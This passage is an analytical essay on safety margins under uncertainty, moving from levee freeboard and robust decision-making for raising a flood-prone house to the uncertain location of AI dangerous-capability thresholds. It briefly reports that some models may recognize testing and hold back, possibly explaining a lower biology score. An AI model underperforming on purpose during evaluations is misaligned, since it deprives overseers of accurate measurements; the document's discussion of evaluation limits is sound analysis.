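How far the allowance moves toward the worst case varies by site. At 90% confidence, the Boston allowance is about two-thirds of the way from the full-confidence figure to the no-confidence figure. In Washington, D.C., where those figures are 0.55 and 1.60 meters, it is only a fifth of the way.

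This method always gives an answer and shows how much of the margin is due to distrust. But a planner has no way to measure β, and must also accept a worst case that here comes from the very projections in doubt. Buchanan and colleagues defended their worst case by noting that other studies had reached similar ones. If those are also too low, the allowance will be too low even for a planner with no confidence in the projections.

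### The Army Corps and the three-foot levee

The US Army Corps of Engineers tried to replace a fixed margin with a calculated one, and had to persuade other agencies and the public to accept it. For decades it had built levees to the estimated height of a design flood, often the base flood, plus three feet. The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000) found that this practice had given communities very different levels of protection. A margin of two feet would have been enough in some places, while others needed six.

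In the early 1990s, the Corps began to calculate the risk instead. Its computer program draws many possible versions of the flood-frequency curve, the relation between flow and water height, and the levee's resistance to collapse. For each version, it works out how the levee would perform. One result is the levee's assurance, the chance that it would contain a given flood, such as the base flood. The Corps' formal term is "conditional nonexceedance probability".

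If the levee fails only when water tops it, and errors in the estimated flood height follow a bell curve, assurance depends on the freeboard divided by the standard error. The table shows the result for the base flood at three levels of uncertainty.

| Standard error of flood height | Assurance from 3 feet of freeboard | Freeboard for 90% assurance | Freeboard for 95% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
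| 1 foot | 99.9% | 1.3 feet | 1.6 feet |
| 2.4 feet | 89% | 3.1 feet | 3.9 feet |
| 4 feet | 77% | 5.1 feet | 6.6 feet |

A rule that requires a set level of assurance therefore gives larger margins where the evidence is poor, unlike a fixed three-foot margin. It also gives a community a reason to improve its measurements, since a smaller standard error permits a lower levee.

Two levees with the same assurance can have different yearly chances of flooding, because that chance also depends on how much higher the rarer floods are. If both have a standard error of one foot and just enough freeboard for 90% assurance, the yearly chance of water over the levee, counting the uncertainty in the estimate, is about 0.46% where λ is 1 foot. Where λ is 3 feet, it is about 0.69%, which is half as large again.

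The change of method soon caused a dispute in Portage, Wisconsin. The Corps recommended the levee with the greatest net economic benefit, as van Dantzig would have done, but that levee was too low to be certified against the base flood. Certification can free property owners behind a levee from having to buy flood insurance. The city, the state's natural resources department and the Association of State Floodplain Managers challenged the study in 1993. Congress later asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the Corps' methods.

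In 1993 the Corps and FEMA agreed to certify any levee that kept the yearly chance of flooding below 1%. They used the mean estimate, and the National Research Council later faulted them for ignoring the uncertainty around it. Some levees that passed gave less protection than the old three-foot rule would have. The two agencies replaced the test with a three-part rule that combined three feet of freeboard with assurance levels of 90% and 95%.

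At one location on Beargrass Creek, in Kentucky, the mean estimate of the yearly chance of flooding was 5.5%, or about once in 18 years. But the simulated values ranged from 0.5% to 15.7%, and a resident could be 90% sure only that the chance was below 11.3%, or about once in nine years.

The Council's committee strongly supported the move to risk analysis and wrote that there should be "no turning back", but it found serious faults in the Corps's calculations. The Corps ignored uncertainty in the skew of the flood-frequency curve, which made its error ranges too narrow. It had not checked its predictions of levee collapse against actual collapses. It also judged each stretch of levee separately, although one breach can flood everyone behind the whole line. If ten stretches each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%.

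The committee disliked assurance as a public measure, calling it "easily misunderstood", and criticized the three-part rule for still giving communities unequal protection. The Council recommended certifying levees by their yearly chance of flooding, counting all possible floods and stating the uncertainty. As a standard, it suggested the median protection that past Corps projects had provided, a yearly flooding chance of about 1 in 230 based on a small sample.

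FEMA still accredits river levees by its three-foot rule. The American Surveyor's *Vantage Point* (2011) notes that the rule adds a fourth foot within 100 feet of any place where the channel narrows. FEMA does not accredit a levee that is higher than the BFE but lacks the required freeboard, even if the levee meets every other standard. It maps the land behind such a levee as Zone D, where the flood hazard is undetermined.

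The Corps has since partly returned to a fixed margin. Its *Certification of Levee Systems for the National Flood Insurance Program* describes a draft rule that sets the levee at the height needed for 90% to 95% certainty of containing the base flood, or at two feet above the best estimate, whichever is higher. The two-foot minimum protects against underestimating the uncertainty, and the certainty requirement makes the levee higher where two feet is too little.

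### A distribution that the parties accept

All of these calculations turn a probability distribution into a height, but someone must first choose the distribution. That took judgment even with van Dantzig's fifty years of tide data. The highest floods tended to lie above the fitted line, which suggested that they came from a different type of storm. When his colleagues analyzed storms with similar paths separately, the extra height needed to halve the chance of flooding rose from 21 to 25 centimeters. For a hundredfold reduction, the extra height rises from 1.4 to 1.7 meters.

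The parties have to agree to use a distribution, but they do not have to believe it is exactly right. A public authority can secure that agreement. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* explains that Dutch standards have set an allowable probability of flooding since 2017, so engineers no longer have to argue about how much risk is acceptable for each dike. They still need an accepted way to calculate whether a dike meets the standard. In Portage, the people who would live behind the levee had not agreed to the Corps's method.

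Without agreement on a distribution, those who want a lower levee can look for one with a thinner tail. For a dangerous-capability threshold, the parties would have to agree on a distribution without anything like the tide record at Hook of Holland.

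## Robust decision-making applied to raising a house

Robust decision-making (RDM) lets people compare options before they agree on a probability distribution. Analysts test each option under many sets of assumptions, including those of people who disagree with each other, and report where it works and where it fails. A conventional analysis instead starts with the odds of each outcome and recommends the option that does best on average, so anyone who distrusts the odds has reason to distrust the recommendation. With RDM, two neighbors who disagree about how often the river will flood may find that they would choose the same floor height anyway. If not, they can at least see which belief leads them to different choices.

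According to RAND's summary of *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, planners have had good reason to lose confidence in their ability to foresee economic, social and technological change. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) writes that robust decision-making (RDM) aims to manage uncertainty through the choice of action rather than rely on science to remove it.

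### The steps of the method

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, proposed testing strategies against hundreds to millions of scenarios and looking for one that does well enough in most of them. They call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. For a house, the analysis has five steps:

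1. The owner and the analysts list the options, the goals and the uncertainties. The options are floor heights, the goals might be a low cost and a dry floor, and the uncertainties include how often the river floods. They also need a model that calculates how each option turns out under given assumptions.
2. A computer runs every option through many states of the world. Each state is one complete set of assumptions, such as a particular flood curve, a house that stands for 70 years and an interest rate of 2%.
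3. The analysts look for the conditions in which each option fails. Software can search thousands of results for a short description of the failures, for example that a floor is too low if the house stands for more than 80 years and damage per flood is at the high end.
4. The owner compares the trade-offs, such as how much more a higher floor costs and how much less often it floods.
5. The analysts revise the options to deal with the failures they found, and test the new ones in the same way.

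The last step can change the answer a great deal. When Lempert and his co-authors applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, they found that no fixed strategy was robust. They then tried strategies that set milestones, followed by one with a "safety valve", and searched for the futures in which the safety-valve strategy did worst. In many robust plans, as in these, the actions change as evidence arrives.

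Lempert and colleagues point out that people are good at inventing strategies but tend to overlook inconvenient facts. Robust decision-making therefore uses computers mainly to search for plausible futures in which a strategy does badly. If a wide search finds none, the case for the strategy is stronger.

### A house in Selinsgrove

*Neglecting uncertainties biases house-elevation decisions to manage riverine flood risks* (Zarekarizi, Srikrishnan and Keller, 2020) applies a version of RDM to a hypothetical house in Selinsgrove, Pennsylvania, near the Susquehanna River. The house has 1,500 square feet of floor space and is worth $300,000. Its lowest floor is 4 feet below the BFE. The owner can leave the house at that height and repair the damage after each flood, or lift it by 3 to 14 feet. FEMA's recommended minimum in Selinsgrove is the BFE plus 1.5 feet, which means lifting this house 5.5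 feet.

The study covers four uncertainties. The supplement by Zarekarizi and colleagues describes two of them as "shallow", meaning that one probability distribution is enough, and two as deep:

- **Flood frequency (shallow):** The researchers fitted a curve to river records that began in 1937. They kept the whole range of curves that fit the data, weighted by how well each one fits.
- **Life of the house (shallow):** They used a distribution from national housing data, with a mean of 61 years and a 90% range of 21 to 105 years.
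- **Flood damage (deep):** They used two published functions that convert the depth of water in a house into damage, and allowed an error of 30% around each.
- **Discount rate (deep):** This is the interest rate that converts future losses into today's money. They used three statistical models of how US rates move, fitted to rates since 1800.

The computer made each state of the world by drawing a value for each uncertainty, switching at random between the rival models for the two deep uncertainties. The researchers then calculated the total cost of each height by adding the cost of lifting the house to the damage expected over its life, in today's money. Averaged over all the states, the total was lowest for a lift of 8.8 feet, which puts the floor 4.8 feet above the BFE. The table compares that height with FEMA's minimum and with leaving the house alone, giving costs as a fraction of the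 house's value.

| | Leave the house | BFE plus 1.5 feet | BFE plus 4.8 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront cost | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Expected total cost | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | — | 1.04 | 1.16 |
| Chance of at least one flood above the floor during the life of the house | 84% | 40% | 22% |
| States of the world that meet all three requirements | 0% | about 14% | 37% |

The benefit-cost ratio is the expected damage the lift prevents divided by the cost of the lift. The three requirements in the last row are a benefit-cost ratio above 1, a total cost of at most 75% of the house's value, and at least a 50% chance that the floor stays dry for the life of the house.

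The higher floor is better on every measure except upfront cost, but it still fails at least one requirement in 63% of the states of the world. The benefit-cost requirement is the hardest to meet. Lifting the house by 5 feet or more pays for itself in only about 40% of the states, although a minority with very heavy damage pull the average benefit-cost ratio above 1. If the owner leaves the house alone, the total cost has a 90% range of 0.17 to 1.61 times the house's value. Near the bottom of that range, a lift that costs half the house's value can't pay for itself.

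The requirements can also conflict. A lift is most likely to pay for itself where floods are frequent and damaging, but the floor is least likely to stay dry there. FEMA's minimum height probably meets all three requirements so rarely because few states are harsh enough to justify the lift but mild enough for a floor only 1.5 feet above the BFE to stay dry. The higher floor can stay dry in more of the harsh states.

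Although the study belongs to the RDM family, the researchers found the height of 4.8 feet by averaging, much as van Dantzig found the height of his dike. They used the share of acceptable states to check the result. They didn't carry out the last step of the method, designing new options for the 63% of states in which the best height fails. Flood insurance and selling the house to the government are obvious candidates, and the researchers list both among the options they left out.

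### Why the extra feet were cheap

Most of the cost of raising an existing house comes from lifting it off its foundation, regardless of height. The estimates that Zarekarizi and colleagues used include a fee of $20,745 for administration, surveys and permits, plus $82.50 per square foot of floor space for a lift of 3 to 7 feet or $86.25 for 7 to 10 feet. Raising the house to FEMA's minimum would cost about $145,000, and raising it to the higher elevation would cost about $152,000.

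The extra 3.3 feet therefore cost about $7,000, or $2,100 a foot. That is 0.7% of the house's value per foot, similar to the cost of freeboard on a new house. The extra feet prevent about $25,000 in expected damage, more than three times their cost, while the benefits of the whole lift are only 1.16 times its cost. Lifts of more than 10 feet cost $103.75 per square foot, which helps to explain why the best height isn't higher. At 14 feet the expected total cost is 67% of the house's value, almost as much as leaving the house alone.

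For an owner in this position, whether to lift the house at all is a close call, but an owner who does lift it should go well above FEMA's minimum. An AI developer could face a similar choice. If building stronger safeguards costs far more than running them for a few extra months, a developer that has to build them anyway can add a wide margin at relatively little extra cost. If the main burden is the delay and lost use while the safeguards are on, each increase in the margin adds substantially to it.

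### Why ignoring uncertainty favored doing nothing

The researchers repeated the calculation with a single best guess for each input and found that raising the house to any height would cost more than it saved. But when they averaged over the full range of assumptions, leaving the house at its current height cost the owner an expected $203,000 in flood damage.

Uncertainty changes the answer because it raises the expected damage but not the cost of lifting the house. Expected damage rises partly because the river records are consistent with rare floods being much higher than the best estimate, but not much lower, so the average over all plausible flood curves is worse than the best estimate. Hunter's allowance for sea-level rise includes a margin for a similar reason.

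The discount rate has a similar effect. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A dollar of damage 50 years from now is worth 61 cents today at 1% and 3 cents at 7%, for an average of 32 cents. At the middle rate of 4%, it is worth only 14 cents. Someone who uses the middle rate therefore values flood damage 50 years from now at less than half its average across the two rates.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the best-guess version also assumes that the house stands for only 30 years, while the mean in the full version is 61. At a 4% discount rate, $1 of damage a year has a present value of about $17 over 30 years and $23 over 61 years, so the longer life alone raises expected damage by almost a third. Zarekarizi and colleagues chose 30 years and 4% because flood studies often use such figures. Their result shows that common assumptions can mislead an owner,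 but not how much of the error comes from ignoring uncertainty and how much from assuming a short life for the house.

They also calculated which uncertainties contribute most to the spread in expected damage. The most important was the shape of the flood curve, which determines how much higher the rarest floods are than ordinary ones. The life of the house and the choice of damage function came next. In a version with a fixed discount rate, that rate mattered most. Over 61 years, damage of $1 a year has a present value of about $35 at a 2% discount rate but $14 at 7%, the rate in FEMA's 2006 guidelines. An owner and an official who agree about the flood risk could therefore still disagree about whether to raise the house, because they use different discount rates.

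### Three ways to measure robustness

Robustness has no single definition, and the choice of measure can change which option ranks best. The table below combines the upfront costs from Selinsgrove with invented flood damage, so it illustrates how the measures work but can't support conclusions about the real river. Each figure is the total cost as a percentage of the house's value.

| State of the world | Leave the house | BFE plus 1.5 feet | BFE plus 4.8 feet |
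|---|---|---|---|
| Few floods | 20 | 49 | 51 |
| Moderate floods | 45 | 57 | 54 |
| Frequent floods | 73 | 67 | 59 |
| Extreme floods | 160 | 92 | 74 |

In the Selinsgrove study, an option's robustness is the share of states in which it is acceptable. The owner sets a requirement and counts the states in which each option meets it. If the total cost must not exceed 75% of the house's value, the higher floor passes in all four states and the other two options pass in three. The higher floor is therefore the most robust by this measure.

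Minimax regret looks at mistakes instead. The regret of an option in a given state is the amount by which it falls short of the best option for that state:

regret = cost of the option − lowest cost of any option in the same state

If floods turn out to be extreme, the higher floor is the best choice at 74, so leaving the house alone has a regret of 160 − 74 = 86. If there are few floods, leaving the house alone is best at 20, so the higher floor has a regret of 51 − 20 = 31. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 86 for leaving the house alone, 29 for the lower floor and 31 for the higher floor, so the rule selects the lower floor.

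That result is odd because the higher floor is cheaper than the lower one in three of the four states and costs only 2 points more in the other. Those three states don't affect the choice because minimax regret compares only the largest regret for each option, and for both floors that occurs when there are few floods and the owner has wasted the cost of the lift. The result also depends on which options the owner considers. If the owner rules out leaving the house alone, the largest regret falls to 18 for the lower floor and 2 for the higher one, so the rule selects the higher floor even though nothing about the river or either floor has changed.

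Lempert and colleagues list other faults that the statistician L. J. Savage, who described the rule in 1950, had already recognized. The rule can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters. When a group uses it, a view gets the same weight however many people hold it, and participants can manipulate the outcome by misstating their beliefs. Lempert and colleagues therefore look for strategies with small regret in many futures rather than relying on the single largest regret.

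Info-gap analysis measures how wrong the best estimate can be before an option fails. The analyst starts from a reference state, usually the best estimate, and moves away from it until the option no longer meets the requirement. The distance to that failure is the option's uncertainty horizon, and the option with the longest horizon is the most robust. In the table, if moderate floods are the reference and the limit is again 75%, the higher floor never fails, while the other two options fail when floods become extreme.

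An option can have a short horizon and still be acceptable in many states farther from the reference state. In the Selinsgrove study, no lift has a benefit-cost ratio above 1 under the single-best-guess assumptions. If an analyst used those assumptions as the reference state and required a ratio above 1, every lift would have a horizon of zero. Yet lifts of 5 feet or more meet that requirement in about 40% of the sampled states. McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics* (2018), consider info-gap unsuitable for deep uncertainty because it assesses robustness only around an expected future. They also object that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor.

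McPhail and colleagues break each measure into three choices to explain why measures rank options differently. A measure can use results, regrets, or a pass or fail. It can count every state or only some, such as the worst. If it counts several states, it also needs a way to combine them, such as an average. Minimax regret uses regrets and counts only the worst state for each option, while the share of acceptable states uses passes and fails and counts every state. Two measures are most likely to rank options differently when these choices differ and neither option is better in every state. If one option is better than another in every state, the measures rank that pair the same way.

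They advise matching the measure to the decision. A pass-or-fail measure suits a firm limit, such as a city's need for enough water or an owner's fixed budget. Regret works better when the decision-maker also worries about spending too much on protection that turns out to be unnecessary. The more severe a failure would be, the more weight the worst states should have.

A study of climate policy shows how much the choice can matter. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each version, then tested every policy in all 100. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy with the best average result, giving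 each version equal probability, ended them nearly thirty years later.

The gap arises because one mistake is much worse than the other. In the worst cases, emitting 500 billion tons of carbon too much caused about fifteen times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, so minimax regret favored caution. Minimax regret doesn't always favor caution. With all three options in the table above, it selected the lower floor, because the largest regret for either floor came from lifting the house unnecessarily, and the lower floor wasted slightly less money.

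### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the analyst decides the result by choosing which futures to test. In the invented table, removing the row for extreme floods makes leaving the house alone the best option by both average cost and minimax regret. Lempert and colleagues reply that analysts should start with too many futures rather than too few. An implausible future does little harm, since people can examine it and remove it if it determines the result, but a missing one can hide a fatal weakness.

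This advice helps find weaknesses, but it doesn't settle which futures are plausible. In the climate study by Rennels and colleagues, the highest regrets came mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists dispute those models, and anyone who rejects them has grounds to reject some of the urgency too. The Selinsgrove study has the opposite problem of testing too narrow a range. It assumed that climate change will not affect the river's floods. Its two damage functions are also closely related, since one comes from FEMA's software and the other combines functions derived from that software.

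Another objection is that the sampling reintroduces probabilities. The 37% figure for the higher floor depends on how often the computer drew each kind of state, and would have been different if it had drawn long-lived houses twice as often. Switching at random between three discount-rate models also gives each a weight, even though the researchers called this uncertainty deep because no single distribution describes it. Reading 37% as the chance that the higher floor will work out well would therefore be a mistake.

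Lempert and his co-authors accept that probabilities have a place, but they prefer to bring them in late, when only a few important uncertainties remain. The analyst can then ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. In the invented table, suppose that few and moderate floods are equally likely, and that frequent and extreme floods are also equally likely. On average, the higher floor costs 20 points more than leaving the house alone in the two mild states and 50 points less in the two harsh ones. If *p* is the chance of a harsh state, the higher floor is cheaper on average when

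50*p* > 20(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 29%. A neighbor who puts the chance at 40% and one who puts it at 80% should both raise the house. They only have to agree that the chance is above 29%, which is much easier than agreeing on a number. If one of them puts it at 20%, the analysis can't resolve the dispute, but it does show them what to argue about. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes a related case for the whole approach, arguing that methods built on predictions can undermine trust when the uncertainty is deep.

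The cut-offs are also value judgments. Nothing about the Susquehanna River implies that an owner should accept a total cost of 75% of the house's value but not 80%, or a 50% chance of flooding but not 55%. In the invented table, lowering the cost limit from 75% to 50% reverses the ranking. Leaving the house alone then passes in two states, the lower floor in one, and the higher floor in none.

A defender of RDM can answer that every method contains such judgments and that RDM makes them easier to see. Van Dantzig's formula, for example, needed a value for human lives. An RDM analyst can show the results for several cut-offs and let each person choose their own. Lempert and colleagues want the parties to understand clearly which values and futures their chosen strategy neglects. This works well for an owner deciding about one house. A town that must write a single height into its building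 code still has to choose one set of cut-offs for everyone, and owners who can't afford the result will object.

The last objection is that one house in one town proves little. Zarekarizi and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis for 1,000 hypothetical houses in Selinsgrove that differed in value, size and floor level. Ignoring uncertainty lowered the best height for every house. The best height was above FEMA's recommendation for 68% of the houses and below it for about 8%. For the remaining 23% or so, the best choice was not to raise the house. FEMA's recommended height passed the benefit-cost test for only 38% of the houses.

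These percentages don't describe real neighborhoods. The researchers drew the value of each house, from $10,000 to $1 million, independently of its size, from 100 to 5,000 square feet, so a very large house in their sample can be worth very little. All 1,000 houses also face flooding from the same river. Raising a house 4.8 feet above the BFE would probably be too much on a river where the rarest floods are only slightly higher than the base flood. The lifting costs came from a study of Louisiana, and different local prices could also change the best height.

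The results are stronger evidence against recommending the same height for every house than for recommending any particular height. FEMA's recommendation depends only on the flood zone and the BFE, while the best height in the study also depended on the house's value, size and current floor level. An owner can find all three quickly, so a rule that used them would not require better knowledge of the river.

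## Why the location of a dangerous-capability threshold is uncertain

A longer record of the Susquehanna and a better survey of its channel would improve the estimated flood level at Selinsgrove. No single kind of evidence would similarly improve the estimate of a dangerous-capability threshold. Developers don't know how much ability an attacker needs, how far their tests understate a model's ability, how much the next model will improve, or how closely training compute tracks ability. Some thresholds are also worded too loosely to specify an exact level.

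### How much ability is enough for harm

Biological weapons show this difficulty best, because almost nobody has carried out a sophisticated biological attack and developers have to infer the danger from tests. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced a rewritten safety policy in February. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk, but passing isn't strong evidence of high risk either. The company applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

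Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, illustrate the gap between test performance and danger. According to figures collected by Anterola and colleagues, human experts score about 22%, while Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% in May 2025 and GPT-5.5 about 52% in April 2026. If the test measured danger directly, models would have been more dangerous than an expert adviser by the middle of 2025.

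*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped people in a real laboratory. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that mimic making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers use the virus to carry genes, and it is not known to cause disease. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

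That result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Mid-2025 models probably did not triple a novice's chance of success on a typical task, but they may have doubled it or made no difference.

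The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. These models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, one of the two that few people finished. Since the core sequence requires all three tasks, a later model that got cloning right could raise the completion rate sharply. It could also make little difference if the main obstacle is manual skill, which both groups learned mostly from YouTube. The participants were also not skilled users of AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

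More trials won't easily resolve this uncertainty. The eight-week trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out the following February. Anthropic, which supported a long laboratory trial, found that stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The trial is most useful as a rough lower bound. It suggests that the threshold for untrained novices was above the capabilities of mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show how far above.

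Anthropic has also scored the protocols that people produce with and without a model. Help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied the scores by 1.82, and help from Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise.

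Even with a precise test score, it would be unclear how much a model would help an attack succeed. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of stages, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If planning succeeds half the time without AI, perfect help with planning can at most double the overall chance. Help with the physical stages could raise it much more, but those stages have the fewest tests. The physical barriers may also weaken as laboratories automate, which would lower the threshold even if the models stayed the same.

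### How far tests understate ability

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed when it can run code, check its work or try again. *Frontier Lag* (2026) therefore treats a claim about a model's capabilities as a claim about the test setup, unless the claim describes how testers elicited them. If a developer's testers put in less effort than an attacker would, the model will seem further from the threshold than it is.

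In 2023, Davidson and colleagues expressed the gain from each such technique as the increase in training compute that would improve a model by the same amount. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold, or about 0.7 and 1.3 orders of magnitude. Those figures are now out of date because developers train current models to use tools and reason at length. Ordinary test scores therefore already include much of the gain that Davidson and colleagues measured.

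*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent measurements of six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, tested under much looser limits than benchmarks usually set. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and it summarized its earlier work when it ran out of memory. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Where published tests use a range of budgets, the gain is measured from the top of the range.

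| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

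No single allowance for elicitation would fit all five tests. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. On FrontierMath, ten times the budget added nearly 12 points on average, and the gain varied by about as much from model to model. Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because the usual budgets for those tests were already large.

Hacking tests seem to be among those where models do better with extra effort. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models in the study were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the researchers never found the models' maximum performance. The researchers also deliberately kept their methods simple, and an attacker who built tools for a particular target could get more out of the models.

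Feedback also improves a model's performance. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 points when they didn't. A hacker gets this kind of feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails, while a novice growing cells may wait days to learn of a mistake. The same model could therefore exceed its test score by more in cyberattacks than in biology.

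McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed-budget test can understate their abilities more than it understated those of older models. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 runs in which a strong model built scaffolding (software and instructions) to guide a weaker one. The gains were large, but they shrank as the weaker model improved, because it had fewer mistakes left to correct. The two results are compatible because little hidden ability remains on a test that a model has nearly mastered, while on harder tasks the gap between measured and actual ability may be growing. A threshold for severe harm is more likely to involve the harder tasks.

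More testing won't reveal a model's full capability if the model holds back. Some recent models show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, and Anterola and colleagues suggest that this could explain the lower result for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Jumps between models

A developer also has to allow for the next model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route in.

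The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

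The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't describe what the public could do with the models. That was the right choice for locating a threshold, which concerns what a model can do without safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The lack of a security team matters more than the disabled safeguards, since a real company might notice an intruder within five hours.

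An improvement looks larger when it appears as a change from all failures to all successes than when it is measured on a graded scale. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. That increase is large, but much smaller than a change from 0% to 100%.

The threshold is hard to locate partly because a modest improvement at each step of a long attack can greatly raise the chance of completing it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack in 3% of its attempts. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it completes the attack in 72% of its attempts.

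Results on The Last Ones fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the 32 steps in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 averaged 22 in April. Only GPT-5.5 finished, in 2 of 10 attempts. A tester who recorded only complete attacks would have had no warning before April, even though the average number of steps completed was already rising.

Counting steps helps only if the pace is steady enough to project. The AI Security Institute also estimates the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert needs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection as well. The first estimate implies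 that task length grows 2.8-fold in a year, and the second implies 5.9-fold growth.

A margin therefore has to be at least as large as the improvement between one test and the next. Suppose the threshold is at 100 units of effective compute and a developer plans to activate stronger safeguards at 10. If it tests one model at 9 units and the next at 120, the first test doesn't trigger the safeguards, and the second comes when the model is already dangerous.

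### Compute as a proxy for ability

The EU sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A common approximation of training compute is six FLOP times the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) times the number of tokens of training text. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

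The two compute thresholds determine which models carry extra legal duties, so the tenfold difference between them does not mean that Europeans think models become dangerous at a tenth of the compute. In the EU, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability. If efficiency improves threefold every year, as in Anthropic's example, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 10²⁵ about 25 months later. A regulator who had set a compute trigger one order of magnitude below the estimated threshold would by then have no margin left, even though the rule hadn't changed. This is like a river channel that narrows every year, so that the same flow reaches a greater height.

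Effective compute corrects for this, but only if a developer can measure how much its methods have improved. That is hard when a new technique helps much more with one ability than with another. A technique that doubled a model's efficiency at ordinary writing might improve its hacking far more, and a single figure for effective compute would not show the difference.

The computing used to run a finished model further weakens the link between training compute and capability. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither law counts the computing used to run the model. All the gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured came from this uncounted computing, so each model's score rose while its training compute stayed the same. On The Last Ones, Anterola and colleagues found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by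 as much as 59%, with no sign of leveling off. Two models on the same side of a legal threshold can therefore differ greatly in what a well-funded user can do with them.

### Wording that fixes no exact level

Better measurement would eventually narrow all of these doubts. It would not help with a threshold whose wording leaves the dangerous level undefined.

One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained "for several months". If "several" means three, the model must add a year of progress beyond the usual trend, and if it means six, two years. Even a team that measured the pace of research perfectly could not say whether a model that sustained the fivefold pace for four months had crossed the threshold.

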